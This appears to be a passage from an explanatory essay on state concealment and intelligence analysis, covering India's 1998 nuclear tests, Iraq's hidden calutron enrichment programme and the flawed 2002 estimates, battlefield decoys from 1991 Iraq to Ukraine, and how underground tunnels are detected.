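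The Americans also misjudged the scientists. In 1996 specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought the pressure to test came from politicians. They reasoned that Indian scientists knew their abilities were limited and feared a failure. Fair writes that the scientists had been pressing for more tests since the first one, in 1974, because it had been inadequate.

This mistaken belief probably did more harm than the concealment. The BJP had published its intentions, so learning them did not require satellites. Officials who thought a test unlikely had little reason to assign more analysts or to question India's assurances. The careful work at Pokhran then produced routine-looking images that matched what they expected, much as the Soviet deception before Bagration had matched German expectations in 1944.

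A warning probably would not have prevented the tests. Jeremiah thought it would not have, and Fair agrees that Washington had little power to dissuade India by 1998. She argues that Washington could instead have planned how to reassure Pakistan, which tested its own devices on 28 May.

### What the protest cost

Clark presents the 1995 protest as the source of India's deception plan. Jeremiah was more cautious, saying that the ambassador's disclosures and the press reports had probably harmed the United States "a little bit". But he thought the protest had probably averted a test, and that intelligence is worth collecting only if governments use it. He advised revealing no more than necessary and then looking for signs the other side did not know about. Clark adds that analysts should have become warier of satellite pictures once India had seen one. In 1998 the Americans were still relying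 mainly on pictures of the same site.

India set off its nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998, 878 days (almost 29 months) after the New York Times exposed its test preparations on 15 December 1995. India probably needed much less time than that to learn to hide its preparations, since for most of those months it had no test to hide. If The Irish Times' sources are right, India began moving equipment underground soon after the newspaper stories. Vajpayee's engineers placed devices in the shafts in May 1996, five months after the protest. If American satellites missed this, India had already learned enough to evade them by then. Fair writes that Washington found out about several of India's abandoned tests at the time or soon afterwards, but it is not publicly known whether satellites detected the 1996 preparations.

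## Iraq's weapons programmes, missed in 1990 and wrongly assumed in 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War American analysts did not know which Iraqi buildings mattered, or even which technology to look for, whereas at Pokhran they knew which site to watch. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected its coordinated programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Twelve years later, partly because of embarrassment over this mistake, the same agencies wrongly reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably held at least 100 tonnes of chemical weapons.

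### What Iraq changed after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) says Saddam Hussein set up a secret weapons programme that September, while Arms Control Wonk (2005) notes that Iraqi scientists dated the effort to the days after the raid. On either account, Iraq decided on a new approach within three months, though it took most of a decade to build the plants.

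The scientists, who had an obvious motive for blaming Israel, also insisted that Osirak had never been part of a weapons plan. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), wrote that Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remained unknown. Both men had inspected Iraqi sites in 1991, and they thought their hosts' account had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavour. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. On 17 August 1981, the US State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent (2021).

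Iraq turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and a bomb needs a high concentration of the lighter uranium-235. The Iraqis considered gaseous diffusion and dropped it, partly because they expected buying the equipment to attract attention. Their main effort went into electromagnetic separation, which they began testing at Tuwaitha in 1982.

The method uses a machine called a calutron, which gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them through a voltage V and bends their path with a magnet of strength B. An atom of mass m and charge q then follows a circle of radius

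r = √(2mV/q) / B.

The radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of its mass, so uranium-238 follows a circle about 0.6 per cent wider than uranium-235. In a machine with a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, and a collector can catch them separately. Each machine handles very little material, so a factory needs dozens of them, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

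American scientists had used calutrons to enrich uranium during the Second World War. By 1991 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was describing them as an "old, expensive, energy-intensive technology", and neither intelligence agencies nor independent experts had seriously considered that a country might choose them. But Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Its engineers started from published American data and added modern electronic controls that kept the machines running more of the time. Any research laboratory could buy the necessary parts without an export licence. The Iraqi state electricity company ordered the largest components, the iron cores of the magnets, as rough castings from a European foundry, and Iraqi workshops machined them to their final shape.

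### The factory at Tarmiya

Iraq built its first full-scale plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to $3 billion. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings to Iraqi specifications, and Iraq then used the plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, in the north.

Tarmiya did not have the ring of fences, anti-aircraft guns or heavy overhead power lines that an analyst would expect at a secret nuclear plant. It did not need them for protection because the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Electricity came through a buried line from a substation several kilometres away, and underground cables connected the main hall to 132 one-megawatt transformers in two buildings beside it. Large filters removed particles from the air leaving the chemistry buildings, which left less to collect downwind.

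Foreign inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, where the research went on. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked its nuclear material, but only what Iraq declared. IAEA inspectors could demand special inspections elsewhere but had never done so. Iraqi scientists made three grams of plutonium in the Soviet-built reactor at Tuwaitha by secretly filling a display model of a fuel bundle with uranium. Davis and Kay add that concealment may have been easier because the United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran.

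During the 1991 war American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible missile or centrifuge factory. Early on, a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then recorded hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the building was important, and their bombers destroyed it and the identical site at Ash Sharqat without knowing what the building was for.

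### How close Iraq was to a bomb

The inspectors eventually estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators. At full performance the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

Only eight separators were running when the war began. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent, and less than a gram above 10 per cent. It could have obtained bomb material sooner by taking the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the Iraqis later admitted planning to do this after a routine IAEA inspection in November 1990, and to have the metal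 ready by April 1991. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* reports that UN inspectors thought Iraq could have finished a bomb design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved some remaining problems. That bomb would have been too wide for Iraq's missiles. The American forecast that Iraq would have a bomb in the late 1990s was therefore several years too late for a crude device, but closer for a weapon that Iraq could have delivered by missile.

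### Chasing the magnets

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new UN Special Commission sent inspectors, and other governments gave them intelligence, including satellite pictures. The IAEA's directors had previously refused to work with intelligence agencies.

When the first inspection team arrived in May 1991, Iraqi staff helped it verify the nuclear material they had already declared. They led it to farmland pits where they had buried reactor fuel during the bombing. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that "the initial omens looked good". But before the visit, the Iraqis had been clearing equipment out of Tuwaitha and had bulldozed rubble from neighbouring buildings into several damaged ones. By the time a second team came in June, the physics building was gone.

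A defector who fled during the first inspection said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Around the same time, observers noticed large circular objects that looked like magnet parts near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. Iraqi crews kept burying them, digging them up and moving them. The observers counted more than 20 of the objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins.

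On 23 June inspectors went to a military site at Abu Ghraib to see the equipment. Guards kept them out, but the inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. They got in three days later, after the UN had protested, and found the site empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection up to then.

On 28 June the team arrived without notice at a transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The United Nations report on the mission lists only 18 inspectors. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower inside the fence, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the compound and photographed the whole convoy. Iraqi security men fired on the photographers and searched them but did not find the film. Officials then assembled a different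 convoy at Fallujah, and the inspectors spent two days confirming that it carried none of the equipment in the pictures.

Nine days after the chase, on 7 July, Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes. It still denied having tried to design a bomb.

### What each side learned

The Iraqis learned that burying an object did little good if satellites could photograph the digging, and that they could empty a compound in several hours. Each inspection of an undeclared site also suggested to them what the satellites had recorded there, as the American protest of 1995 later did for India. The inspectors learned to come without warning and to look for documents as well as machines.

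Iraqi officials had moved the programme's records from place to place since the inspections began, and inspectors found almost no documents at research or production sites. In September a team led by Kay searched two buildings in Baghdad at dawn on successive days. The first contained reports on a bomb design, and the second contained purchasing and personnel records. The second building was across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months. Iraqi forces detained the team in the car park for four days, but the UN eventually obtained some 70,000 pages, and Iraq again admitted activities it could no longer deny.

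Iraq had imported enough material for thousands of centrifuges, which are much smaller than calutrons and easier to hide, but handed over only a few. Davis and Kay worried that a hidden centrifuge plant remained, and the suspicion lasted for years. Investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 found that it had built just four centrifuges by 1990 and ended the work in 1991. The Iraqis had largely told the truth when they said they had had little success with centrifuges.

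### Weapons destroyed without records

Iraq at first hid part of its chemical arsenal, expecting inspections to be brief and ineffective. After an especially intrusive search in late June 1991, it secretly destroyed the hidden weapons that summer but kept some documents and equipment. In March 1992 it told the UN about the destruction but could not prove it. In a 1997 letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq explained that nobody had kept records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Iraqis had also diverted some missile tooling and hidden it, so inspectors had good reason to doubt the rest of Iraq's account.

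In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan, and Iraq released many documents it had been hiding. Iraq cooperated more from then on, but the documents mainly convinced outsiders that it had been lying all along. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for failing to see events as Iraq's leaders did. The reviewers concluded that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995 (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012).

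Saddam still obstructed the inspectors, and they left in 1998. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that he feared a thorough inspection would show Iran how weak Iraq was, and that he hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

### The estimate of October 2002

The main American assessment before the invasion was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint formal judgment. It stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes, much of it "added in the last year", and that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005 the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President Bush, compared these claims with the Survey Group's findings. The group had found no chemical stockpile, only scattered munitions from before 1991, and no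 attempt to revive nuclear weapons work.

The chemical judgment depended mainly on satellite pictures of tanker trucks. Iraq had used these trucks, known as the Samarra type, to support chemical weapons shipments in the 1980s. Analysts saw them at ammunition depots from March 2002 and inferred that the depots were moving chemical munitions. From the number of trucks, they inferred that chemical munitions had reached ordinary army units, and they took this to mean that Iraq must have started making them again. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites with the help of its former commanders and concluded that the activity was routine maintenance and supply.

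Each step depended on the one before. If an analyst gives each of three such steps an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the previous one is, the conclusion has only a 51 per cent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The commission complained that the estimate did not convey this accumulated uncertainty.

The apparent increase in truck traffic may also have been an illusion, because American satellites began taking many more pictures of suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the same month analysts first noticed the increase. If a tanker is at a depot one day in five, ten pictures taken on different days will show it about twice and 25 will show it about five times, even though traffic has not changed. Analysts should have divided the number of sightings by the number of pictures, but many did not know how much coverage had grown. Some depots had no earlier series of pictures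 for comparison.

The nuclear judgment relied largely on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but Energy Department experts thought they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. The CIA dismissed the rocket explanation as a probable "cover story". The Survey Group later accepted that explanation, though it found some inconsistencies, such as Iraq's request for such precise tubes.

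Analysts also blamed Iraqi deception when satellite pictures from 2001 contradicted an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons plants. Curveball had made the story up. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN that an intercepted order to "remove" mentions of nerve agents was proof of concealment. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study later concluded that he had misread an attempt by Iraqi officers to comply with the inspections.

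### Why missing evidence cannot prove concealment

The commission wrote that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". They took suspicious activity as a sign of weapons, and its absence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. This reasoning violates probability theory. Before a search, an analyst's confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels that the possible results would produce, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding suspicious activity would raise confidence that Iraq had weapons, finding none has to lower it.

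Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a search would find them 40 per cent of the time if they existed and never produce a false find. If the search finds nothing, the probability of weapons becomes

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.48 / 0.68 ≈ 71 per cent.

If the probability that Iraq has weapons is 80 per cent before a search, and Iraq hides them so well that the search would find them only 10 per cent of the time, then finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.72 / 0.92, or 78 per cent. With perfect concealment, it stays at 80 per cent. Skilful concealment makes an empty search less informative, but can never turn it into evidence for weapons.

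If an analyst is 80 per cent confident that Iraq has hidden weapons, five empty searches, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of finding any that exist, reduce that confidence to about 24 per cent. If each search has a 10 per cent chance, confidence falls only to about 70 per cent. Five visits to the same depot would also count for less than visits to five different places. The dispute over Iraq should therefore have been about how likely the searches were to succeed. The failure to find Iraq's programmes before 1991 was a poor guide to this, because inspectors had then checked only declared material, while from 1991 to 1998 they could go almost anywhere, though Iraq often obstructed them.

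Silence can sometimes be evidence of hiding, as when a radio network goes quiet only during satellite passes. But an analyst who accepts this must also become less confident that something is being hidden when the network transmits as normal during those passes.

The WMD Commission blamed analysts for never testing their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons, though it did not blame them for suspecting this, given Iraq's obstruction. In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks. Several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. In its letter to the president, the commission said that analysts had believed what they reported and "were simply wrong".

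The truth would still have been hard to establish. Probably only six or seven senior Iraqis knew that Saddam had halted the programmes, and he told his generals only in December 2002. Even then, some generals expected chemical weapons to appear if the conventional defences failed. Saddam also misjudged the Americans, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* (2004).

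## Decoys in war, from Iraq in 1991 to Ukraine

During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted the trucks from which Iraq launched Scud ballistic missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but investigators later could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Most and possibly all of the targets they hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors.

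A decoy is a false object built for an enemy to mistake for a real one. According to Finabel (2025), an association of European armies, American doctrine counts an imitation as a decoy if it is meant to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead the people who evaluate what those devices record.

### How a decoy works against each sensor

To fool a camera, a decoy needs the right outline, size, colour and shadow, and only as much detail as the picture can show. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises that magazine's reporting, describes an imitation armoured vehicle made of thick canvas over a wooden frame. The decoy would probably not deceive anyone close up, but it could mislead the operator of a distant drone.

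To fool a radar, a decoy needs metal. The cheapest way to get a strong echo is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the corner of a box. A radar pulse that enters the corner bounces off the plates and leaves in the direction it came from. If the plates are triangles with short edges of length a, and the radar's wavelength is λ, the strongest echo matches that of an object with a radar cross-section of

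σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ².

A radar reflector with edges of half a metre has a radar cross-section (σ) of about 290 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. A metal ball would have to be 19 metres across to return the same echo. Doubling the length of the edges makes the echo 16 times stronger. Ukrainian workers cut radar reflectors from old barrels of Lukoil, a Russian oil company, according to The Irish Times (2023). In a sharp radar image, however, a single reflector appears as one bright point, while a tank appears as several.

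Thermal sights detect heat, so a decoy needs something warm where the engine or gun barrel should be. According to a Financial Times article republished by Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company that makes decoys, the company's designers added metal to their imitation howitzers. When heated, the metal looks like the barrel of a gun that fires dozens of rounds a day. Yugoslav soldiers used simpler methods in 1999. A RAND study quoted by Business Insider describes wood-burning stoves with chimneys angled like gun barrels, and containers of water that warmed in the sun inside fake vehicles.

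To deceive a signals receiver, a decoy has to transmit, as the obsolete radars at Soviet dummy positions were meant to do. Some modern decoy drones send out false electromagnetic signatures.

### How long a decoy has to last

A decoy in war has to look real only until the enemy has fired a weapon it cannot call back. Lenfestey and colleagues accept that good intelligence work can expose fakes, but point out that it takes time, which the deceiver can use. By contrast, a dummy server shown to an inspector would have to look real for the whole visit, and a false missile base might have to look real for years.

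Attackers often cannot wait, because real weapons move. Haun (2019), who flew American A-10s over Kosovo, recalls in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that intelligence more than six hours old seldom led to a successful strike. Cole (1999), in *Intelligence*, claims that Serbian troops knew they had 12 hours between a reconnaissance flight and the air strike, and used the time to replace real vehicles with dummies. Cole gives no source, but such a delay would explain why pilots found fakes where photographs had shown real armour.

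### The hunt for Scud launchers, 1991

Iraq fired 40 missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, more than 80 per cent of them at night. The best account of the hunt for the launchers is the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, commissioned by the US Air Force and quoted at length on Frontline's *weapons* page. The coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against targets connected with Iraq's missiles. Strike crews saw 42 launches, but they could find the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases. The launchers would drive to hiding places, and even an aircraft circling nearby had little chance of picking out a truck in the dark. Special forces claimed to have destroyed another 20 or so launchers.

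The survey does not separate the decoys Iraq built from passing tanker trucks, whose heat and radar echoes the crews could not tell from a launcher's. Ordinary traffic therefore gave Iraq some of its protection. Friedman, a harsher critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, complained that the Air Force could not find launchers that were "not masked in any way". His complaint is hard to reconcile with the survey, which describes hiding places that the coalition had not located before the war.

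The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's launches, even if it destroyed no launchers. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits it with cutting them from an average of five a day in the first ten days to one a day in the remaining 33. Crews who feared aircraft would have spent more time hiding and less time firing. But the department's only evidence is the timing, and Iraq could also have been saving its missiles. The survey notes that Iraq's weekly launch rate was lower than in its 1988 missile campaign against Iran.

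### The Kosovo damage dispute, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, from March to June 1999, to stop its forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 3,000 metres to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the weather was good on only 21 days. Published estimates of Yugoslav equipment hit or destroyed in Kosovo differ by a factor of up to 36.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
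|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

These figures appear together in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by Rebecca Grant, a consultant to the US Air Force who defends NATO's count. NATO's assessors reviewed almost 2,000 pilot reports and accepted 1,102 that were backed by a second source, such as cockpit video or a later photograph. Investigators on the ground found only 26 destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO judged that the other 67 had been severely damaged and that the Yugoslavs had taken them away.

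The dispute is mainly about those 67. Grant writes that the Yugoslavs had about a hundred heavy transporters and that armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, reaches the opposite conclusion on the grounds that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, the investigators found no drag marks, and the departing units appeared to be in good order. Estimates of how many tanks Yugoslavia had in Kosovo ran from 300 to 400. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk 1999) reports that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal. If that count is right, NATO could not have hit 93 of 300 tanks, and hitting 93 of 400 would have left at most 57 others to leave later.

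Yugoslavia's arms control declarations show its national stock of tanks falling by only nine during the year, from 1,025 to 1,016, and its self-propelled guns by one. These losses are too low if the 26 wrecks were all Yugoslav army vehicles, so the declarations were probably incomplete. RAND analysts also had doubts about them. Even so, the ground evidence makes it much more likely that about 26 vehicles were destroyed beyond repair than 93. It is unknown how many others the Yugoslavs repaired.

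Nobody knows how much of the gap came from decoys. Grant reports only 25 among the 1,102 accepted strikes (about 2 per cent), but the assessors could count only the decoys they recognised, and little remains of a wooden tank after it burns. Haun writes that a target which disappeared when struck was probably a decoy. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks supposedly damaged were made of wood and plastic sheeting. Some of the errors had nothing to do with decoys. A letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek notes that 40 of the 956 munitions NATO used against tanks were precision-guided.

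Haun returned to Kosovo in 2010 and visited six of the places he had bombed. Witnesses confirmed his report wherever he had seen the target himself. His one failure was a barn near the village of Viti, where he had relied on indirect signs. Fresh earth berms like those that protected Serbian tanks stood beside it, muddy tracks led to its door, and intelligence had placed armour in the village. These signs correctly indicated that tanks had used the barn, but the tanks had left the day before the strike, and the owners had moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep.

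He also argues that pilots were right to bomb suspected decoys, because targets were rare and bombs were plentiful. He rejects the tank count as a measure of success. Yugoslav soldiers who feared air attack hid their tanks and used stolen cars to continue expelling civilians.

### Ukraine's decoys and their cost

Haun's argument depends on bombs being cheap, but in the summer of 2022 Russia was using expensive cruise missiles against Ukraine's US-supplied HIMARS rocket launchers. Ukraine built wooden copies of the launchers. Ukrainform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, citing The Washington Post, describes how Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official said the decoys drew at least ten Kalibr missiles within a few weeks, though the official spoke anonymously and had reason to exaggerate.

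Metinvest had made at least 250 decoys of howitzers, radars and other equipment by 2023, for a few thousand dollars each (Business Insider). The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Russian forces had destroyed roughly half. *True to life but without the price tag*, a CNN report by Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, includes a bolder claim from the company, that Russia targeted hundreds almost as soon as they were in place. Both the Post's and CNN's figures come from Metinvest itself.

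Unlike most deceivers, the company can tell when a decoy has worked, because the Russians blow it up. "When they sit for too long we know we need to change the design," its manager said.

Let d be the price of a decoy, p the chance that it draws a shot and M the cost of the munition. Counting only wasted munitions, the decoy pays if

p × M > d.

If decoys cost $3,000 each and half of them draw fire, they cost the defender less than they cost the enemy whenever the enemy uses a munition worth more than $6,000. If a Kalibr missile costs $1 million, the money wasted on ten of them would buy more than 3,000 decoys. The defender also gains if a decoy occupies a drone and its operators for an hour, or if a real gun survives because the enemy fired elsewhere. But soldiers have to transport the decoy and set it up within range of enemy fire.

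Decoys also reduce the share of apparent targets that are real. If an army has R real launchers and D decoys that the enemy cannot tell apart, that share is R / (R + D), or 25 per cent with 20 launchers and 60 decoys. If destroying a launcher is worth $4 million to the attacker, one shot at a random target is worth $1 million on average, just enough to cover a $1 million missile. With a $100,000 weapon, the attacker would still gain on average against 38 decoys for every launcher.

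The attacker can also inspect targets before firing. If drone operators recognise 80 per cent of the decoys, only 12 of the 60 still pass as real, and the share of real targets rises to 20 in 32, or 62.5 per cent. Inspection takes time, and some launchers will drive away during it.

### Russia's inflatable army

Russia has long bought inflatable weapons from a domestic company, Rusbal. By 2026 it was also buying them from China, where a manufacturer called Gauss advertises copies of tanks, jets, missile launchers and radars. Some inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*. The Daily Telegraph investigated this trade in November 2026 and found $121.8 million of Russian imports from China under the relevant customs code since 2022, but that code also covers camping equipment and sporting goods, so the military share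 is unknown.

Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę* describes an advertisement in which a Gauss saleswoman recounts an order for 500 inflatable tanks. She says the same customer then asked for heating pads and metallic paint, and later for jets and radar vehicles. If the story is true, the buyer had found that shape alone was not enough. Gauss claims that its products have passed tests in combat and can deceive radar, but no independent source has confirmed this.

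Satellite pictures have also shown outlines of bombers painted on the tarmac of Russian air bases, and barges with radar reflectors moored near the bridge to Crimea. A painted aircraft costs almost nothing, but it casts no shadow and doesn't reflect radar as a real one would, so at best it can mislead someone who glances at a single overhead photograph.

### What gives a decoy away

Two soldiers can carry an inflatable tank into a field, so it leaves none of the tracks that a real tank weighing tens of tonnes would. Glavcom's *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів* lists signs by which Ukrainian drone operators recognise Russian fakes, including missing tracks, badly made parts and, in one video, a gun barrel that seemed to be deflating. Russian troops have responded by making false tracks.

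Heat is hard to fake for a whole day. A real vehicle warms when its engine runs and cools slowly afterwards, and its steel stays warm after sunset, when a decoy's thin fabric has already cooled. A heating pad left on constantly produces a steady glow that no working vehicle has. Real weapons also have other equipment and people around them, such as ammunition trucks for howitzers, generators for radars, and soldiers who come and go.

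The longer an analyst sees a weapon stay still, the more likely it is to be a decoy. Suppose a real howitzer has a 20 per cent chance of moving on any day. The chance that it stays put for 14 days is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 per cent. If a quarter of the apparent howitzers are real and the decoys never move, one that has not moved for two weeks has about a 1.4 per cent chance of being real. The deceiver can defeat this test by moving the decoys. TEMERLAND, a company in Kyiv, is developing dummy tanks on civilian trucks that operators can drive by remote control. But a decoy that moves, heats up and receives visits from supply trucks costs far more than an inflatable one, and needs soldiers who could be doing something else.

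### Decoys under constant drone observation

Drones now watch much of the front in Ukraine continuously, which should help analysts apply these tests. Yet Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Telegraph that drones have made decoys more important. Armies can no longer hide large equipment, so they need false targets to draw attention away from it. Cheap drones also shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. Despite this surveillance, a Russian Lancet attack drone struck a wooden Leopard tank under a camouflage net in Donetsk Oblast in 2024.

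Decoys have become less cost-effective near the front. A small attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars, much less than a Metinvest decoy howitzer, and its pilot can inspect a suspicious gun up close before striking. Farther back, where the attacker has fewer drones and relies on missiles, a decoy can still make the attacker waste an expensive one. No published study measures how often decoys work under constant observation, and continued purchases show only that armies expect them to. Drones have probably made crude, static decoys less useful close to the front while increasing demand for better ones.

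Some drones now select their own targets. In November 2026 UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that Russian troops were putting uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns in pickup trucks along supply roads, probably to attract Ukrainian drones with machine vision. Such a drone selects a target within seconds, with no analyst to notice that the figures never move. There is no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

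## Underground facilities and muffled nuclear tests

Armies in Ukraine use decoys partly because they cannot hide large equipment from drones. A state with years to prepare can put its equipment underground. Light does not pass through rock, satellite radar barely penetrates it, and a thick layer spreads out the heat of whatever lies beneath. But builders have to dig the tunnel, and the people who work in it need air, power and a way in. Satellites can therefore usually show that a tunnel exists, when the builders dug it and roughly how big it is, but seldom what is inside.

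### What digging leaves on the surface

Digging a tunnel 500 metres long with a cross-section of 40 square metres, wide enough for two trucks to pass, means removing 20,000 cubic metres of solid rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space because of the gaps between the pieces, so the heap outside would grow to about 30,000 cubic metres. Trucks that hold 12 cubic metres would need 2,500 trips to move it. If the crew advances five metres a day, the work takes 100 days, with 25 loaded trucks leaving the tunnel each day. Piled five metres high, the rock would cover 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch.

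An analyst can run this calculation backwards. Two pictures from different angles give the height of the heap and so its volume V, and the tunnel mouth gives an idea of the cross-section A. The length of the tunnel is then

L = V / (k × A),

where k is the factor by which the rock swells. For hard rock k could be anything from about 1.3 to 1.7, so a heap of 30,000 cubic metres would indicate 440 to 580 metres of tunnel. The cross-section is a bigger source of error. The same heap could come from a hall only 200 metres long with a section of 100 square metres, and its entrance might look no different. The heap limits how much space the builders made, but says little about what they wanted it for.

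Builders can interfere with the estimate by dumping the rock into a river, using it in road embankments or adding it to the waste of an existing mine. A working mine is especially good cover because it already has trucks, waste heaps and regular blasting.

Other signs remain after the digging stops. Each entrance needs a road, and machinery needs a power line, though Iraq buried the line to its enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Ventilation shafts have to reach the surface, and the warm air from them may show up in infrared images.

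### Sensing the tunnel itself

Radar satellites can compare the echoes from two passes along nearly the same path. If the ground has moved a distance d towards or away from the satellite, the phase of the echo shifts by

φ = 4πd / λ,

where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a movement of 1.5 centimetres produces a full cycle. Researchers used radar images to measure how a North Korean nuclear test in 2017 had shifted the mountain above it. A deep tunnel in hard rock hardly moves the surface at all, but radar comparison can still pick out fresh spoil and tyre tracks around the entrance, since they change the pattern of echoes.

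A tunnel is also a gap in the mass of the mountain, which makes gravity directly above it slightly weaker. For a long horizontal tunnel at depth z, the reduction is

Δg = 2GρA / z,

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ the density of the rock. With a section of 40 square metres, a depth of 100 metres and a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, gravity falls by about 15 parts in a billion. Good field instruments can measure that. But a surveyor would have to carry one across the ground above the tunnel and correct for the shape of the mountain, which has a far larger effect. Gravity surveys are therefore useful mainly to inspectors who already have access.

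Seismic instruments close to a tunnel can record drilling and blasting, but a state is unlikely to let a rival install them. South Korea could monitor a North Korean tunnel from its own side of the border, but its engineers needed a defector's account to know where to drill. In 1974 the defector described a tunnel that the North was digging towards Seoul. The engineers drilled rows of boreholes and filled them with water, and in 1978 an underground blast made water spout from one of them.

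### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex under construction in North Korea. It was at Kumchang-ri, north-west of the country's nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Officials feared it would house a plutonium reactor or a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Either would have violated a 1994 agreement in which North Korea froze its nuclear programme.

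North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access, then agreed in March 1999 to let Americans visit. Washington increased its food aid around the same time and denied that this was a payment. The American team went in May and found a large tunnel complex that was unfinished and empty. The State Department concluded in June that the site contained no reactor or extraction plant and that its layout suited neither, although large modifications might make it usable. A second visit in 2000 found nothing to change that conclusion.

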